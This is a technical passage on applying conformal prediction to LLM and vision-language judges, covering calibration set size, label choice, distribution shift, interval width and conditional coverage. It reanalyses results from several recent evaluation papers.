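| 200 | 181 | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 500 | 451 | 1.3 points | Under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.9 points | Under 0.1% |

With the clothing shop's 19 labels, there is a one in five chance that coverage is below 85%. A hundred labels are enough for a trial, and 200 to 500 make a serious shortfall unlikely. Further precision takes many more labels, because halving the standard deviation of coverage requires four times as many. Tied scores can raise coverage but cannot lower it.

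These counts cover only the labels that set the threshold, not those that train CQR or R2CCP. They also assume that the labels are independent. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) calibrates a rubric judge on about 2,000 criterion labels from only 200 prompts. A judge that misunderstands one prompt may get several of its criteria wrong together, so the labels are probably worth fewer than 2,000 independent ones. For the same reason, the shop should label one answer to each of 100 questions rather than five answers to each of 20.

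### Shortfalls too large to be chance

Some of the coverage figures that Sheng and colleagues report are far below 90%. On their four reasoning datasets, from the ROSCOE collection, the histogram method CHR averaged between 69% and 82% coverage with the SocREval prompt and fell as low as 56% with G-Eval. The researchers suggest that ROSCOE has too few samples for good calibration.

A small sample can't explain averages this low. Having few labels makes coverage more variable, but with random splits its average should still be at least 90%. Each half of a ROSCOE dataset has about 100 items, so with a correct split procedure, the standard deviation of coverage would be about 4.2 points for one split and only 0.8 points for the average of 30 splits.

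The paper's appendix fits the earlier suspicion that CHR's training and calibration items overlapped. CHR trains a neural network, here for 1,000 passes through the data, but the paper mentions only a calibration half and a test half. Overfitting from such an overlap is less severe with more data, and CHR came closer to the target on SummEval, where each half has 800 items and coverage ranged from 80% to 91%. But the paper doesn't say which items trained the network, so the cause remains uncertain.

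R2CCP's smaller shortfall may instead come from using too few items for calibration and setting the threshold one rank too low. With SocREval, its average coverage on ROSCOE was 84% to 88%, and the standard deviation across splits was 7 to 10 points, about twice what 100 calibration items should give. If the software used 80 of those items for training and set the threshold at the 18th smallest of the other 20 scores, rather than the correct 19th, expected coverage would be 18/21, or 86%, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. Both figures fall within the observed ranges, although the paper doesn't describe such a split.

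This would also explain why average coverage rose towards 90% when Sheng and colleagues gave R2CCP a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the calibration set. With the correct rank, average coverage would have been at least 90% at every size.

Liu makes a similar mistake with the rank when merging intervals from several judges. The proof uses the correct rank, but the description of the method uses the plain 90% quantile. With that quantile and only about 20 items in the second calibration set on ROSCOE, expected coverage would again be 86%, so the mistake can explain only part of the fall to 74.0% on CosmosQA.

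Ordinal APS, which keeps adding neighbouring ratings until the set holds enough probability, had the lowest coverage. On SummEval fluency with GPT-4o mini, it covered 13.65% of the labels. The judge's fluency ratings were about two points away from the human labels on average, and the sets had an average width of only 1.78, so most of them missed the label. A correct procedure would have compensated with very wide sets. This happened with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose fluency ratings were also poor. Its sets had an average width of 3.76 and covered 91.08% of the labels.

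The appendix makes the GPT-4o mini result harder to explain. It defines the nonconformity score for Ordinal APS as 1 if the label is in the set and 0 if it isn't. This is backwards, because a higher score should mean a worse fit. A threshold based on these scores could only be 0 or 1, so every set would contain either one label or the whole scale. The reported widths and coverage don't match this, so the software probably used a different rule.

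The mismatch between SummEval's averaged labels and the judge's whole-number ratings may also be a cause, but it wouldn't explain why Ordinal APS covered only 48% to 74% of ROSCOE's labels, which are whole numbers, with GPT-4o mini and SocREval. The paper alone doesn't provide enough evidence to determine the cause.

A user can test conformal software by randomly splitting the labelled items in half 30 times and averaging the coverage. With 100 items in each half, an average more than about 2.5 percentage points below the target indicates a fault that extra labels may not fix.

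### What the labels record

Conformal intervals cover the recorded label, which may differ from the answer's true quality. Coverage also depends on whether that label is an average or a single rating. In the jacket example, Answer A's three ratings were 2, 2 and 3, which average 2.33. An interval from 2.2 to 4.0 contains the average but misses two of the three ratings. If the shop calibrates on averages and later checks coverage with one rater per answer, coverage may seem too low even though the intervals still cover the averages at the intended rate.

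Rounding the average also changes the target. It turns 2.33 into 2 and 3.67 into 4, which makes labels easier to read but shifts them by up to a third of a point. Rounded and unrounded averages are both valid if the calibration labels and the later checks follow the same rule.

Sheng and colleagues measured how far a single rating can be from the average of three raters. They treated one randomly chosen rating as a judge's score and calculated a conformal interval around it. On SummEval, the interval had to be 0.67 points wide for consistency, 1.33 for fluency, and 2.00 for coherence and relevance. A single coherence rating can therefore easily be a point away from the average.

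They conclude that R2CCP consistently matches or beats this human baseline, but for coherence, GPT-4o mini's interval was 2.65 long and covered 89.9% of labels, while the human interval was shorter and covered 95.6%. The comparison also unfairly favours the human because the rater's own score makes up a third of the average, and unfairly favours R2CCP because it learns to correct the judge's errors while the rater's go uncorrected.

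Random disagreement among raters usually widens the intervals, so users can see there is a problem, but a bias that all the raters share may go unnoticed. Sheng and colleagues give the example of teachers who underrate essays written in certain linguistic styles. Calibrating on these teachers' marks would carry the bias into the intervals, yet coverage would still be 90% if the same teachers labelled the test essays. A different group of raters would have to re-mark some of the essays to find the bias.

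### Choosing what counts as one item

The items in the calibration set have to match what the user wants to know. The shop needs labelled answers to find out how far to trust the judge's rating of the chatbot's next answer. But to find out how far the judge's average for a new chatbot could be from the human average, it needs several chatbots that both the judge and people have rated. Each chatbot then counts as one item, however many answers it has written.

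Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, apply this idea to Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use. On this scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. The researchers took 55 language models from Chatbot Arena and had each of eight judges compare about 25,000 pairs of answers. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate two Elo ratings for each model, one from the judge's verdicts and one from human votes.
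2. Divide the gap between them by the standard error of the judge's version. This is the nonconformity score, $S_i = |\text{Elo}_{\text{judge},i} - \text{Elo}_{\text{human},i}| \,/\, \text{SE}_i$.
3. Find the threshold $\hat q$ from the scores of 27 models.
4. Give a new model the interval $\text{Elo}_{\text{judge}} \pm \hat q \times \text{SE}$. The new model needs no human votes.

The 25,000 comparisons amount to only 27 calibration items. Counting each comparison separately would be a mistake, because a judge that favours a model may do so in all of that model's comparisons. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 26th smallest of the 27 scores, which gives an expected coverage of 26/28, or 93%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

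The standard error in step 2 can't reveal this kind of bias, because every resample of a model's comparisons contains it. When the researchers reduced every verdict to a win, tie or loss, the judges underrated the weakest quarter of models by 61 points on average and overrated the strongest quarter by 40. Part of the problem is that a win by 9 to 8 counts as much as a win by 8 to 2. Kargi and Salinas therefore convert the judge's score difference $s$ into a win probability, $1/(1+e^{-\beta s})$, and estimate $\beta$ from human votes on other models.

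This change reduced the average error from 45.9 Elo points to 17.9. The median interval width, which varied by judge, fell from 132–261 points to 74–143. Coverage was close to or above 90% with either kind of verdict, so the benefit was mainly narrower intervals.

The guarantee holds on average over models, so it may not hold for the strongest ones. Even with the win probabilities, the judges underrated the top quarter of models by 24 points on average. Users who care most about new frontier models should check coverage for strong models separately.

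### When the items or the judge change

Four common changes can break exchangeability:

| Change | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| New systems or topics | The spread of ratings changes, and audits find more misses | Label some of the new items, or reweight the old ones |
| Edited judge prompt | Ratings of the calibration items change | Rerun the judge on those items and recalculate the threshold |
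| Silently updated judge | Ratings of the calibration items change although the prompt is the same | As for an edited prompt |
| Outputs optimised against the judge | The judge's average rises, but human ratings don't | Label outputs from the latest version |

Coverage can fall severely when the content being judged differs from the calibration data. Sheng and colleagues calibrated R2CCP on news summaries and tested it on dialogue summaries, and vice versa. Across 24 combinations of judge, criterion and direction, coverage ranged from 18% to 93%, and only one combination reached 90%. Coverage was worst for consistency when R2CCP was calibrated on news. Those intervals were about 0.6 long, while intervals calibrated on dialogues were about 1.8 long.

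Coverage drops less for Elo ratings. Kargi and Salinas applied thresholds from their main dataset to two others, using five judges. Coverage fell to 71.2% on a collection with newer models and to 82.4% on a French one. Recalculating the threshold with human ratings from each new dataset raised coverage to 94.0% and 94.6%. The old value of $\beta$ still corrected the judge's scores almost as well as a new one, so a good correction doesn't mean that the old threshold is still valid.

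In another test, the researchers calibrated on models that appeared before a May 2025 cutoff and tested on later ones from the same dataset. Average coverage was 93.0% with win probabilities but 77.8% with wins, ties and losses, probably because newer models tend to be stronger and the win/tie/loss verdicts overrate strong models. Removing this error, which grows with model strength, makes the intervals more reliable for later models, but the French results show that it doesn't make them valid everywhere.

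Some signs of an unreliable judge can be detected without human labels. On the French data, the judge Qwen3-32B chose a different winner in 46.8% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Kargi and Salinas recommend replacing a judge whose scores are this unreliable.

If only the mix of topics changes, weighted conformal prediction may save some relabelling. Suppose 80 of the shop's 100 calibration items are about returns and 20 are about deliveries. A threshold that covers 95% of the returns and 70% of the deliveries has 90% coverage overall. If half the new questions are about deliveries, coverage falls to 82.5%.

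The weighted method counts each old return 0.625 times and each delivery 2.5 times, then picks the threshold by total weight instead of by rank. With these weights, the 100 labels give about as much precision as 64 equally weighted ones. The method also assumes that the judge's errors within each topic haven't changed, and it doesn't work for a topic that the calibration set lacks. Kargi and Salinas suggested the method as an extension but did not test it.

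After a prompt edit, the human labels are still correct, so the user can keep them, rerun the judge on the calibration items and recalculate the threshold. Using the edited prompt only on new items would break exchangeability. When Sheng and colleagues tried five rewordings of the G-Eval prompt with GPT-4o mini, the average interval widths for coherence stayed between 2.97 and 3.03. They report separate intervals for each wording, so this doesn't show that a threshold from one prompt works with another. A user who keeps editing the prompt until the errors on the calibration items shrink needs a fresh calibration set, because the old one has become training data.

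A silent update by the provider calls for the same remedy, but the user has to notice it first. Rerunning the judge on a fixed set of items every week and comparing the ratings with normal run-to-run variation would reveal most of the important changes. Using a fixed model version, where the provider offers one, reduces the risk of a silent update. Kargi and Salinas cite a leaderboard that shows how much the judge can matter. Gemini 2.5's win rate was 79.0% with one judge and 49.1% with another, but the stated margins of error were only 2 to 2.5 points because they didn't include the effect of changing the judge.

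Selecting outputs by the judge's rating can reduce coverage even if the judge and the system under test stay the same. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of answers, one point too high on 5% and one point too low on 5%. An interval containing only the judge's rating has 90% coverage. If the chatbot writes eight answers that all deserve a 3 and the shop keeps the one with the highest rating, that answer will be overrated whenever the judge overrates any of the eight. The chance that the judge overrates none is $0.95^8$, so coverage falls to 66%. Calibrating on answers that have gone through the same selection restores the guarantee.

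Training a model to score well with the judge is harder to handle because the model's answers keep changing. Pan and colleagues use their calibrated rubric scores as training rewards, but the theorem behind their weights requires the calibration and new items to be exchangeable, which becomes less plausible as the answers change. The safest remedy is to collect new labels for answers from recent versions of the model.

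A spot audit is the most direct check for all these changes. If a user labels 50 random new items and true coverage is 90%, about five labels should fall outside their intervals. An alarm set at ten or more misses would go off about 2% of the time if coverage is still 90%, 96% of the time if it has fallen to 70%, but only 56% of the time if it has fallen to 80%. Detecting smaller declines reliably therefore requires a larger audit.

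Where labels arrive continuously, adaptive conformal prediction can adjust the intervals after each one. It changes the working error rate $\alpha_t$ by the rule

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the label and 0 otherwise. With a target of 90% and $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers the working error rate by 0.009, which tends to widen the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.001. Over a long run, coverage approaches 90% even if the items keep changing. It can still be poor for a while after a sudden change, and the method works only as long as people keep supplying labels.

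## What interval width says about a judge, a criterion and a single item

Sheng et al. and Liu measure an evaluation's uncertainty by the width of its conformal interval. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, go further and use width to decide which individual ratings to trust. But width also depends on how much the human labels vary and on how the conformal method turns a rating into an interval, so a wide interval doesn't always mean the judge is unreliable.

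### Set sizes and preference cycles on SummEval

Gupta and Kumar used 30 news articles from SummEval, each with summaries from eight systems. Their judges were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Mistral Small 3.1, all far behind current models. Each judge rated the 240 summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The reference label was the average human rating, rounded to a whole number. The nonconformity score was the plain residual, and each combination of judge and criterion had its own threshold.

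The judges also compared every pair of summaries of the same article. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, these three preferences form a cycle, and no ranking can satisfy them all. The table shows the range across the four judges for the conformal sets and the average across judges for the cycles.

| Criterion | Labels in the set | Coverage (target 90%) | Articles with at least one cycle |
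|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.82 to 3.17 | 92.8% to 96.1% | 48% |
| Coherence | 3.04 to 4.51 | 93.4% to 97.1% | 45% |
| Consistency | 4.48 to 4.98 | 94.2% to 99.6% | 50% |
| Fluency | 4.76 to 4.99 | 96.7% to 100% | 58% |

Coverage exceeds the target because whole-number residuals have many ties. On fluency, the sets contain almost the whole scale.

Between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples formed cycles, depending on the judge and criterion, but 33% to 67% of articles had at least one. Gupta and Kumar conclude that inconsistency is widespread despite the low overall rate. But each article's eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a low rate can produce a cycle in many articles. If Llama's 0.8% on coherence were spread at random, about 36% of articles would have a cycle, compared with the 33% observed.

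On coherence, 4.1% of Mistral's triples were cycles. If the cycles were independent, about 90% of articles would have at least one, but only 50% did, so the cycles were concentrated in certain articles. On the worst article, 17 of the 56 triples were cycles, compared with an average of 14 for coin flips and a maximum of 20 for eight summaries. Mistral's preferences on that article contain almost no usable ranking. Counting cycles is a good way to find such cases without human labels.

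A low cycle count doesn't show that a ranking is correct. A judge that always chose the first summary would produce no cycles if the systems always appeared in the same order. Removing the cycles improved the ranking's agreement with the human one for Llama, reduced it for GPT-4o mini and didn't change it for the other two.

Gupta and Kumar also argue that both tests identify fluency and consistency as the unreliable criteria. The cycle counts support this only weakly. The count for consistency is barely different from the one for relevance, and with 30 articles even the count for fluency could be partly due to chance. Cycles are also more likely when summaries are almost equally good, as they often are on fluency.

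### Why width follows the rating

Gupta and Kumar's main claim is that the ratings with wide sets are the most likely to be wrong. Across 1,918 ratings from all judges and criteria, the rank correlation between set size and the judge's error was 0.576.

With a fixed residual threshold, however, the size of a set depends only on the judge's rating and the ends of the scale. If the threshold is 1, the set for a rating of 3 contains 2, 3 and 4. The set for a rating of 5 contains only 4 and 5, because the scale ends at 5.

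| Threshold | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Rating 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 labels | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 labels | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 labels | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 labels | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A less accurate rating can therefore get a smaller set. In the jacket example, the human label for Answer A is 2 and the judge's rating is 4. With a threshold of 2, the set contains the labels 2 to 5. If the judge had rated the answer 5, the set would contain only 3 to 5, which leaves out the human label.

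Pooling criteria can explain why set size correlated with error. Suppose every set has three labels on one criterion and five on another, and the judge's average error is 0.5 on the first and 2 on the second. Pooling the two produces a strong correlation, although every item within a criterion has the same set size. A user can learn from this correlation which criterion has larger errors, but not which items do.

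Gupta and Kumar's breakdown by criterion shows this effect. The correlation was 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. These figures still pool four judges with different thresholds. For single judges on coherence, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.18.

The highest correlation between set size and error for a single judge was Qwen's 0.65 on consistency. Most human labels for consistency are 5, so a rating of 5 is usually right and gets a smaller set, while a rating of 3 is usually two points off and gets a larger one. A user could get the same information from the rating alone, because this judge's low consistency ratings are often wrong.

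Gupta and Kumar suggest accepting a rating if its prediction set has one or two labels. At a threshold of 1, this rule accepts every rating of 1 or 5 and no others, and at a threshold of 2 or more it accepts none. They acknowledge that a score based on the judge's token probabilities might be more informative than the residual.

Another option is to calibrate separately for each rating the judge can give. If its 5s are nearly always right but its 4s include many answers that people rate 2, a 5 gets a small prediction set and a 4 gets a large one. This requires no extra calls to the judge, but each rating needs its own human labels.

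### Whether judges agree on what is hard

Different judges tended to give large sets to the same summaries. The average correlation between two judges' set sizes was 0.38 for fluency, 0.36 for relevance, 0.32 for consistency and 0.10 for coherence. Gupta and Kumar take this as evidence that set size measures the difficulty of the text rather than the quirks of one judge.

But if set size depends on the rating, two judges will produce sets of the same size whenever their ratings are equally far from the middle of the scale. If both wrongly gave a summary a 5, both would produce small sets, and the summary would look easy to grade. The correlations show that the judges' ratings are related, but not whether both judges find the same summaries hard to grade.

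A better test would directly compare the judges' errors among summaries with the same human label. The label has to be the same because judges often avoid the ends of the scale. Two such judges would both make large errors on the worst summaries, even if neither found any particular summary hard to assess.

### Opposite results for the same criteria

Sheng and colleagues also used SummEval, but their narrowest R2CCP intervals were for consistency and fluency, the two criteria on which Gupta and Kumar found the widest sets. Sheng and colleagues conclude that judges are confident about summaries, especially about fluency, while Gupta and Kumar warn against trusting any judge on fluency. Both studies used GPT-4o mini, so the choice of judge can't explain the conflict.

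The explanation is that the studies treat the judge's bias differently. Gupta and Kumar measured how far the raw rating was from the label. R2CCP learns to predict the label from the judge's logits, so it can correct a judge that is consistently too harsh. The table compares the two for GPT-4o mini. The average errors in both columns come from Sheng and colleagues, who used interval midpoints as corrected ratings.

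| Criterion | Average error, raw rating | Labels in Gupta and Kumar's set | Average error, corrected rating | Width with R2CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.79 | 3.17 | 0.51 | 1.97 |
| Coherence | 1.06 | 4.51 | 0.72 | 2.62 |
| Consistency | 1.07 | 4.76 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | 1.98 | 4.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |

The criteria rank in the same order by raw error as by Gupta and Kumar's set sizes, and in the same order by corrected error as by R2CCP width. The ranking by raw error also matches the ranking by set size for Qwen2.5-72B, which both studies also used. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The raw fluency ratings are far from the human ratings, but the human ratings are easy to predict.

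The consistency and fluency labels are easy to predict because most of them are close to 5. *ReFeR* (2024), which tests a different judging method on the dataset, reports that about 1,300 of the 1,600 consistency labels and 1,100 of the fluency labels are exactly 5. In *SummEval* (2020), which introduced the dataset, most summarisation systems have average human scores above 4.8 on consistency, while their averages on coherence range from 2.28 to 4.18. The experts also disagreed most about coherence and relevance, which makes those labels harder to predict.

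The fluency sets are large because the judges' ratings are much lower than the human ones. If a judge gives nearly every summary a 3 and people give nearly every summary a 5, the threshold is 2, and the set around a 3 is the whole scale. Gupta and Kumar attribute the large sets to the lack of variation in fluency, which leaves a judge few differences to detect, but a judge that gave every summary a 5 would have tiny residuals and small sets.

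Some of this harshness may come from the prompts. The original annotators looked for formatting problems, capitalisation errors and obviously ungrammatical sentences, and rated summaries in groups of five. Gupta and Kumar's prompt shows one summary, names the criterion without defining it and describes a 5 as "Excellent". A summary with no errors could easily earn a 5 under the annotators' instructions and a 3 or 4 under this prompt. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) finds similar mismatches in other work on SummEval. Of three papers it examined, one gave the judge no definition of fluency and another used its own.

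The rating scale may explain the fluency error in Sheng and colleagues' results. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) notes that G-Eval's published fluency prompt uses a scale of 1 to 3, while the human raters used 1 to 5. A judge using that prompt would give a perfect summary a 3, two points below the human label, and the average error in the table is almost exactly two points. Sheng and colleagues made only small changes to the G-Eval prompts, but they don't print their fluency prompt, so this remains a guess.

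Before deciding that a judge can't assess a criterion, a user should check that the judge's prompt matches the raters' instructions. If the prediction sets are still large, the next step is to subtract the judge's average error, measured on separate items, from its scores and recalculate the sets. If they shrink sharply, that suggests a bias that is easy to correct.

### An interval without a judge

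Narrow intervals need a similar check. If nearly every human label is 5, a narrow interval around 5 will have high coverage even if the judge's score doesn't depend on the summary. On SummEval, an interval containing only the label 5 would cover about 81% of the consistency labels and 69% of the fluency labels. The judge's intervals should therefore be compared with the narrowest ones that human labels alone can produce.

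When labels are mostly high, the nonconformity score can be $5 - y$. Suppose the clothing shop's 19 human labels are eleven 5s, four 4s, three 3s and one 2. The 18th smallest score is 2, so every new answer gets the interval from 3 to 5. The coverage guarantee still holds, because the proof doesn't require a judge. When labels don't cluster at one end, the score can be the distance from the median of a separate set of labelled items.

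For a learned method such as R2CCP, the cleanest control is to replace the judge's logits with the same constant for every item and retrain the method. Nothing else changes, so if the intervals are narrower with the real logits than with this control, the reduction must come from the judge. The human baseline of Sheng and colleagues differs from this control because it centres the interval on one rater's score for the same item.

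None of the studies discussed here includes this control, but one of them reports enough about its labels to estimate the result.

### Judges that grade answers about images

*VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The main dataset has 5,717 answers to questions about images, from 14 tasks such as reading charts and judging photographs. One person rated each answer from 1 to 5. The results here are for LLaVA-Critic-7B, a small model trained as a judge, before rounding to whole numbers. An interval can be at most 4 wide.

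| Method | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|
| R2CCP | 90.0% | 3.05 |
| CHR | 88.0% | 2.97 |
| Boosted LCP | 86.3% | 3.02 |
| Fixed residual | 89.5% | 3.23 |
| LVD | 89.4% | 3.21 |
| Boosted CQR | 87.8% | 3.54 |
| CQR | 99.6% | 3.95 |
| Asymmetric CQR | 99.6% | 3.95 |
| Ordinal APS | 99.9% | 3.99 |

The fixed-residual method, which Sheng and colleagues left out, gives intervals only 0.18 wider than R2CCP's. Kumar and colleagues apply it to a prediction learned from the judge's token probabilities rather than to the raw rating, and that prediction already corrects for bias. Most of the benefit may therefore come from this correction rather than from varying the width between items.

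CQR returns almost the whole scale, probably because it allows about 5% of labels to fall below the interval and 5% above it. In this dataset, 11% of labels are 1 and 23% are 5, so CQR has to include both ends of the scale unless the judge's output makes one of them unlikely for a particular answer.

We can also estimate the control without a judge from the label counts. An interval from 2 to 5 for every answer has a width of 3 and covers 88.8% of labels. Widening the interval to the whole scale for a random share of answers raises coverage to match that of any of the judges. The table compares this control with R2CCP for all three judges, before and after rounding.

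| Judge | Coverage | Width with the judge | Width without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 90.0% | 3.05 | 3.11 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | 89.1% | 3.13 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 2.85 | 3.09 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B, rounded | 98.1% | 3.60 | 3.83 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, rounded | 98.1% | 3.70 | 3.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rounded | 98.0% | 3.41 | 3.82 |

Before rounding, LLaVA-Critic barely narrows the interval and Phi-4 makes it slightly wider. The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, because their intervals have fractional ends that a user could trim without losing any labels. After rounding, all three judges give narrower intervals than the control, but the largest reduction is about 0.4 points on a five-point scale.

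Interval width is no more useful for finding individual errors here, even though R2CCP can adjust it for each answer. LLaVA-Critic's intervals averaged 2.98 when its rating was exactly right, 3.12 when it was two points off and 2.89 when it was four points off. The largest errors had the narrowest intervals on average, and only 5.7% of those intervals contained the human label.

Width differed much more between tasks. When Kumar and colleagues calibrated each task separately, LLaVA-Critic's average width ranged from 2.08 for judging the look of photographs to 3.50 for reading infographics. The order of the tasks by width was nearly the same for the other judges, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.82. Since each task had its own calibration, this agreement is better evidence of shared difficulty than Gupta and Kumar's set sizes. It might still reflect the labels, because a task on which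 people give mostly 4s would have narrow intervals with any judge.

#### Ranking and scoring

The title's claim that judges can rank but not score is based on results from tasks such as ChartQA, which asks about charts. LLaVA-Critic's ratings correlated best with human ratings on that task (0.507), but the intervals were wide (3.08). On WIT, a set of images from Wikipedia, the intervals were narrower (2.38), although the correlation was only 0.164.

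Differences in how widely the labels vary could produce this pattern. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the human labels and $\rho$ is their correlation with the judge's ratings, the error that remains after the best straight-line correction has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

Chart answers tend to be either right or wrong, so suppose $\sigma$ is 1.5 for them and 1.0 for the Wikipedia answers. The remaining error is then about 1.29 for charts and 0.99 for Wikipedia. The judge reduces the error more on charts, but its intervals are still wider there because the labels vary more.

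Kumar and colleagues measure the contrast with a ranking-scoring gap, $|\rho| - (1 - w/4)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation and $w$ is the average interval width. The gap is 0.28 for ChartQA and −0.24 for WIT. The correlation and the width are easier to interpret separately, because the gap is 0 both for a perfect judge with zero-width intervals and for a useless judge whose intervals cover the whole scale.

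The phrase "can rank" is also generous. Over the whole dataset, LLaVA-Critic's Kendall correlation with the human ratings was 0.30. Without ties, that would mean ordering about 65% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. It is fair to conclude that these judges' ratings are too imprecise for a fixed pass mark, but not that their rankings are good.

#### The same judge on captions

On Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions, LLaVA-Critic's intervals averaged only 0.68, at almost the same coverage. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to a clearer task and to labels averaged over several raters. Both factors change at once in this comparison, so it can't show how much each contributes.

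They also conclude that width depends mainly on the task and the labels, but their results for Phi-4 contradict this. With its reasoning switched off, Phi-4's ratings of the same captions had almost no correlation with the human ratings (0.036), and its intervals had an average width of 2.96. LLaVA-Critic's intervals were less than a quarter as wide on identical captions and labels, so width can also depend heavily on the judge.

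The token probabilities don't have to be well calibrated. On the main dataset, Gemini gave its chosen rating a probability above 0.99 on 83% of answers, yet it had the narrowest intervals of the three judges. R2CCP can learn from the small probabilities on the other ratings. Adding the other two judges' probabilities to Gemini's widened the intervals from 2.85 to 3.14, perhaps because there were too few labels to learn from 15 numbers per answer instead of five.

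### Marginal and conditional coverage

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all items. Conditional coverage is the stronger requirement that the interval reach the target for every kind of item:

$$P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every } x$$

Here $X$ is everything known about the item before anyone labels it, $Y$ is the label and $C(X)$ is the interval. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues explain in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) that no method can guarantee coverage conditional on $X$ without strong assumptions about the data. The calibration set may contain nothing similar to an unusual item, in which case its labels can't show how wrong the judge is on that item.

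The image study shows how much an average can hide. Before rounding, R2CCP with LLaVA-Critic had 90.0% coverage overall, but coverage varied greatly with the human label:

| Human label | Coverage | Average error of the judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0% | 1.67 too high |
| 2 | 86.9% | 1.13 too high |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.77 too high |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.11 too high |
| 5 | 92.4% | 0.80 too low |

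The intervals miss nearly half of the worst answers, which are often the ones a user most needs to catch. The judge still helps here, because the control without a judge would cover a label of 1 only when it returned the whole scale, about 11% of the time. Average width barely reflects this benefit.

#### Calibrating each group separately

Between an overall average and a guarantee for every item, there are useful compromises. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) describes a general version, which it credits to Gibbs and colleagues. The user chooses a set of non-negative functions $f$ and requires that, for each one,

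$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\bigr)\bigr] \ge 0$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the interval contains the label and 0 otherwise. If the only function is $f = 1$, the requirement is ordinary marginal coverage. If $f$ is 1 for questions about deliveries and 0 for everything else, the requirement is 90% coverage among delivery questions. Including every possible function would again require a guarantee for each item, which is impossible.

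When the groups don't overlap, the simplest method is to set a separate threshold for each, known as Mondrian conformal prediction. Kumar and colleagues sorted the 14 tasks into easy, medium and hard according to their interval widths on separate pilot data. These are the results for LLaVA-Critic after rounding:

| Tasks | Coverage, one threshold | Width | Coverage, separate thresholds | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
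| Easy | 99.0% | 3.55 | 97.5% | 2.96 |
| Medium | 99.1% | 3.60 | 98.7% | 3.49 |
| Hard | 96.7% | 3.63 | 98.2% | 3.78 |

Separate thresholds narrowed the intervals on easy tasks by 17% and widened them slightly on hard ones. This made width a better indicator of task difficulty, since the difference in width between easy and hard tasks grew from 0.08 to 0.82. Coverage was well above 90% in every group with or without separate thresholds, because rounding moved many interval endpoints outward.

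Each group needs enough labels of its own. In the shop's calibration set, a single threshold covered 95% of the 80 return questions but only 70% of the 20 delivery questions. Separate thresholds would raise expected coverage for deliveries to about 90%, but with only 20 labels, the standard deviation of that coverage is 6 percentage points, compared with 3 for returns. The shop would do better to label more delivery questions before relying on their intervals.

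The user must also be able to identify the group before knowing the human label, for example by topic, criterion or the judge's own rating. To maintain coverage on the worst answers, a user can instead test each candidate label against its own threshold. For example, the label 1 stays in the set if its nonconformity score is no higher than the threshold from calibration items that people rated 1. This guarantees the target coverage for each label but usually produces larger sets.

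#### Checking coverage within groups

The usual check is to measure coverage in each group and average the distances from 90%. Braun and colleagues warn that this needs many items per group. Even if true coverage were exactly 90% in every group, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 5 percentage points with 25 items per group, and about 1 point with 400.

Grouping by set size is especially relevant to Gupta and Kumar's claim, because a small set is a poor reason to trust a rating if the smallest sets contain the label less often than the larger ones. With a fixed threshold, grouping by set size amounts to checking coverage at each end of the rating scale and in the middle.

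Braun and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need groups chosen in advance. It trains a classifier to predict from an item's features whether the interval will contain the label, then tests the classifier on items it hasn't seen. If coverage is 90% for every kind of item, no classifier can do better on average than always predicting a 90% chance. A classifier that does better has identified a kind of item for which coverage is too high or too low.

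In the shop's case, always predicting 90% gives an average squared error of 0.090, and a classifier that knows the topic can reduce it to 0.080. The difference of 0.010 is the average squared gap between actual and target coverage. A weak classifier would give a smaller difference, so a result near zero doesn't prove that coverage is even.

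## Accepting verdicts under a bound on the error rate

An interval has little use when a judge chooses between two answers, because the prediction set contains either one answer, which is an ordinary verdict, or both, which is an abstention. In practice, the user has to decide which verdicts to accept and which to pass to a person or a stronger judge.

A selective judge decides this with a threshold $\lambda$. It returns its verdict $f(x)$ if the confidence score $c(x)$ is at least $\lambda$, and otherwise abstains. The user picks the highest tolerable error rate $\alpha$ and wants

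$$P\bigl(f(x) \ne y \mid c(x) \ge \lambda\bigr) \le \alpha$$

where $y$ is the reference label. Labelled items give only an estimate of this error rate, and the estimate may be too low by luck, so the threshold needs a safety margin.

### Trust or Escalate

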